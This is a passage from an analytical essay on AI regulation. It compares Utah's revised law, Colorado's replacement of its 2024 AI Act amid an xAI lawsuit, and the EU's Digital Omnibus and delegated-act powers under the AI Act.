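Utah's legislature reassessed the law, and the expiry date may have helped by putting it on the agenda. But Utah often passes AI bills, so the legislature might have narrowed the duty anyway. In 2026, more than a year before the testing programme was due to expire, legislators also considered changing it. According to a bill summary on the Better Utah Institute's tracker, the changes would place a new emphasis on responsible deployment and allow longer agreements with participants.

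The Digital Omnibus contains a smaller expiry date. For 18 months from July 2026, testing bodies already approved under certain product laws can assess high-risk AI without separate approval under the AI Act, provided they meet some conditions. They must apply for that approval by 28 January 2028. The date sets a deadline for the testing bodies but doesn't require anyone to review whether the rule was a good idea.

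### Colorado's replacement

Colorado's governor signed a much more ambitious law in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as those about jobs or loans. Companies would have needed risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The law had no expiry date and was not due to take effect for almost two years.

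Colorado legislators moved the effective date of the state's 2024 AI law from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. They had been trying to revise the law since it was signed, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and the original law will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

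Colorado's new law covers "automated decision making technology" that materially influences important decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a shift towards transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that the new law drops the old one's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The state must now write detailed rules, which was optional under the old law.

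The new law copes well with new output channels in one respect, because it applies to influence on a decision, whether the software gives a score, writes a report or rejects an applicant by itself. New York's law on hiring software is more vulnerable because it refers to "simplified output". The warehouse's purchasing assistant would still be outside the new law, because ordering goods is not a decision about a consumer.

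But the comparison by Shook, Hardy & Bacon shows that developers are liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. This raises the same problem as intended purpose under the EU AI Act, because the developer of a general office agent could point out that it never sold the product for hiring.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay its enforcement. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court order had suspended enforcement of both the old and new laws. The suspension would last until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI did not have to make that request until the state had finished its rules. Companies may therefore have to comply from January with a law that the state can't yet enforce.

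Utah's legislators revised their law after nearly a year of use, while Colorado's replaced theirs before it took effect. Nobody can now say whether the impact assessments in Colorado's original law would have caught discrimination or only produced paperwork. The EU also lacks evidence about its high-risk duties, which it postponed but did not replace. A long delay before a law takes effect gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to change the law before there is any evidence about how it works.

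### Executive amendment and the cost of waiting

Ojanen objected to delegated acts because they let officials change a law without a new parliamentary vote. The EU procedure only partly answers this objection. The Parliament can block a delegated act, but it has to organise a majority within a few months, and if it does nothing, the act takes effect. Lobbyists and citizens may also notice a parliamentary debate more readily than a technical amendment to an annex.

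The objection is weaker for adjusting the compute threshold, which is largely a technical question that the Commission's experts are probably better placed to answer than a parliamentary committee. But removing a use from the high-risk list would take protection away from people who may never hear about it, as would using the new power to limit duties for products. By August 2027 the Commission must decide where other EU laws already protect people equally well, and a mistake would weaken the Act without a vote.

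However, people can suffer harm while a legislature deliberates. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A delegated act could be much quicker, though drafting and consultation come before the three-month objection period.

Legislatures have sometimes revised AI laws quickly. The EU passed the Digital Omnibus in about eight months. Colorado's replacement law took less than two weeks from introduction to signature, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, although legislators had spent two years arguing over earlier versions. In both cases a start date was weeks away and affected companies wanted relief. There is no similar deadline for adding purchasing agents to the AI Act, and the companies that use them have little reason to ask for the change.

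The Commission's own powers have so far done little to speed up revisions, because it has lacked evidence. To add a high-risk use to the list, it must show that the risk is comparable to those of uses already listed, and in its first assessment it expected much of the evidence to come from applying the rules. Those rules now apply from December 2027, only 20 months before the first five-year term of its powers ends. Until they apply, it has to rely heavily on sources such as the OECD's database, which collects mostly incidents covered by the media and is likely to miss errors such as an agent ordering the wrong goods for a warehouse.
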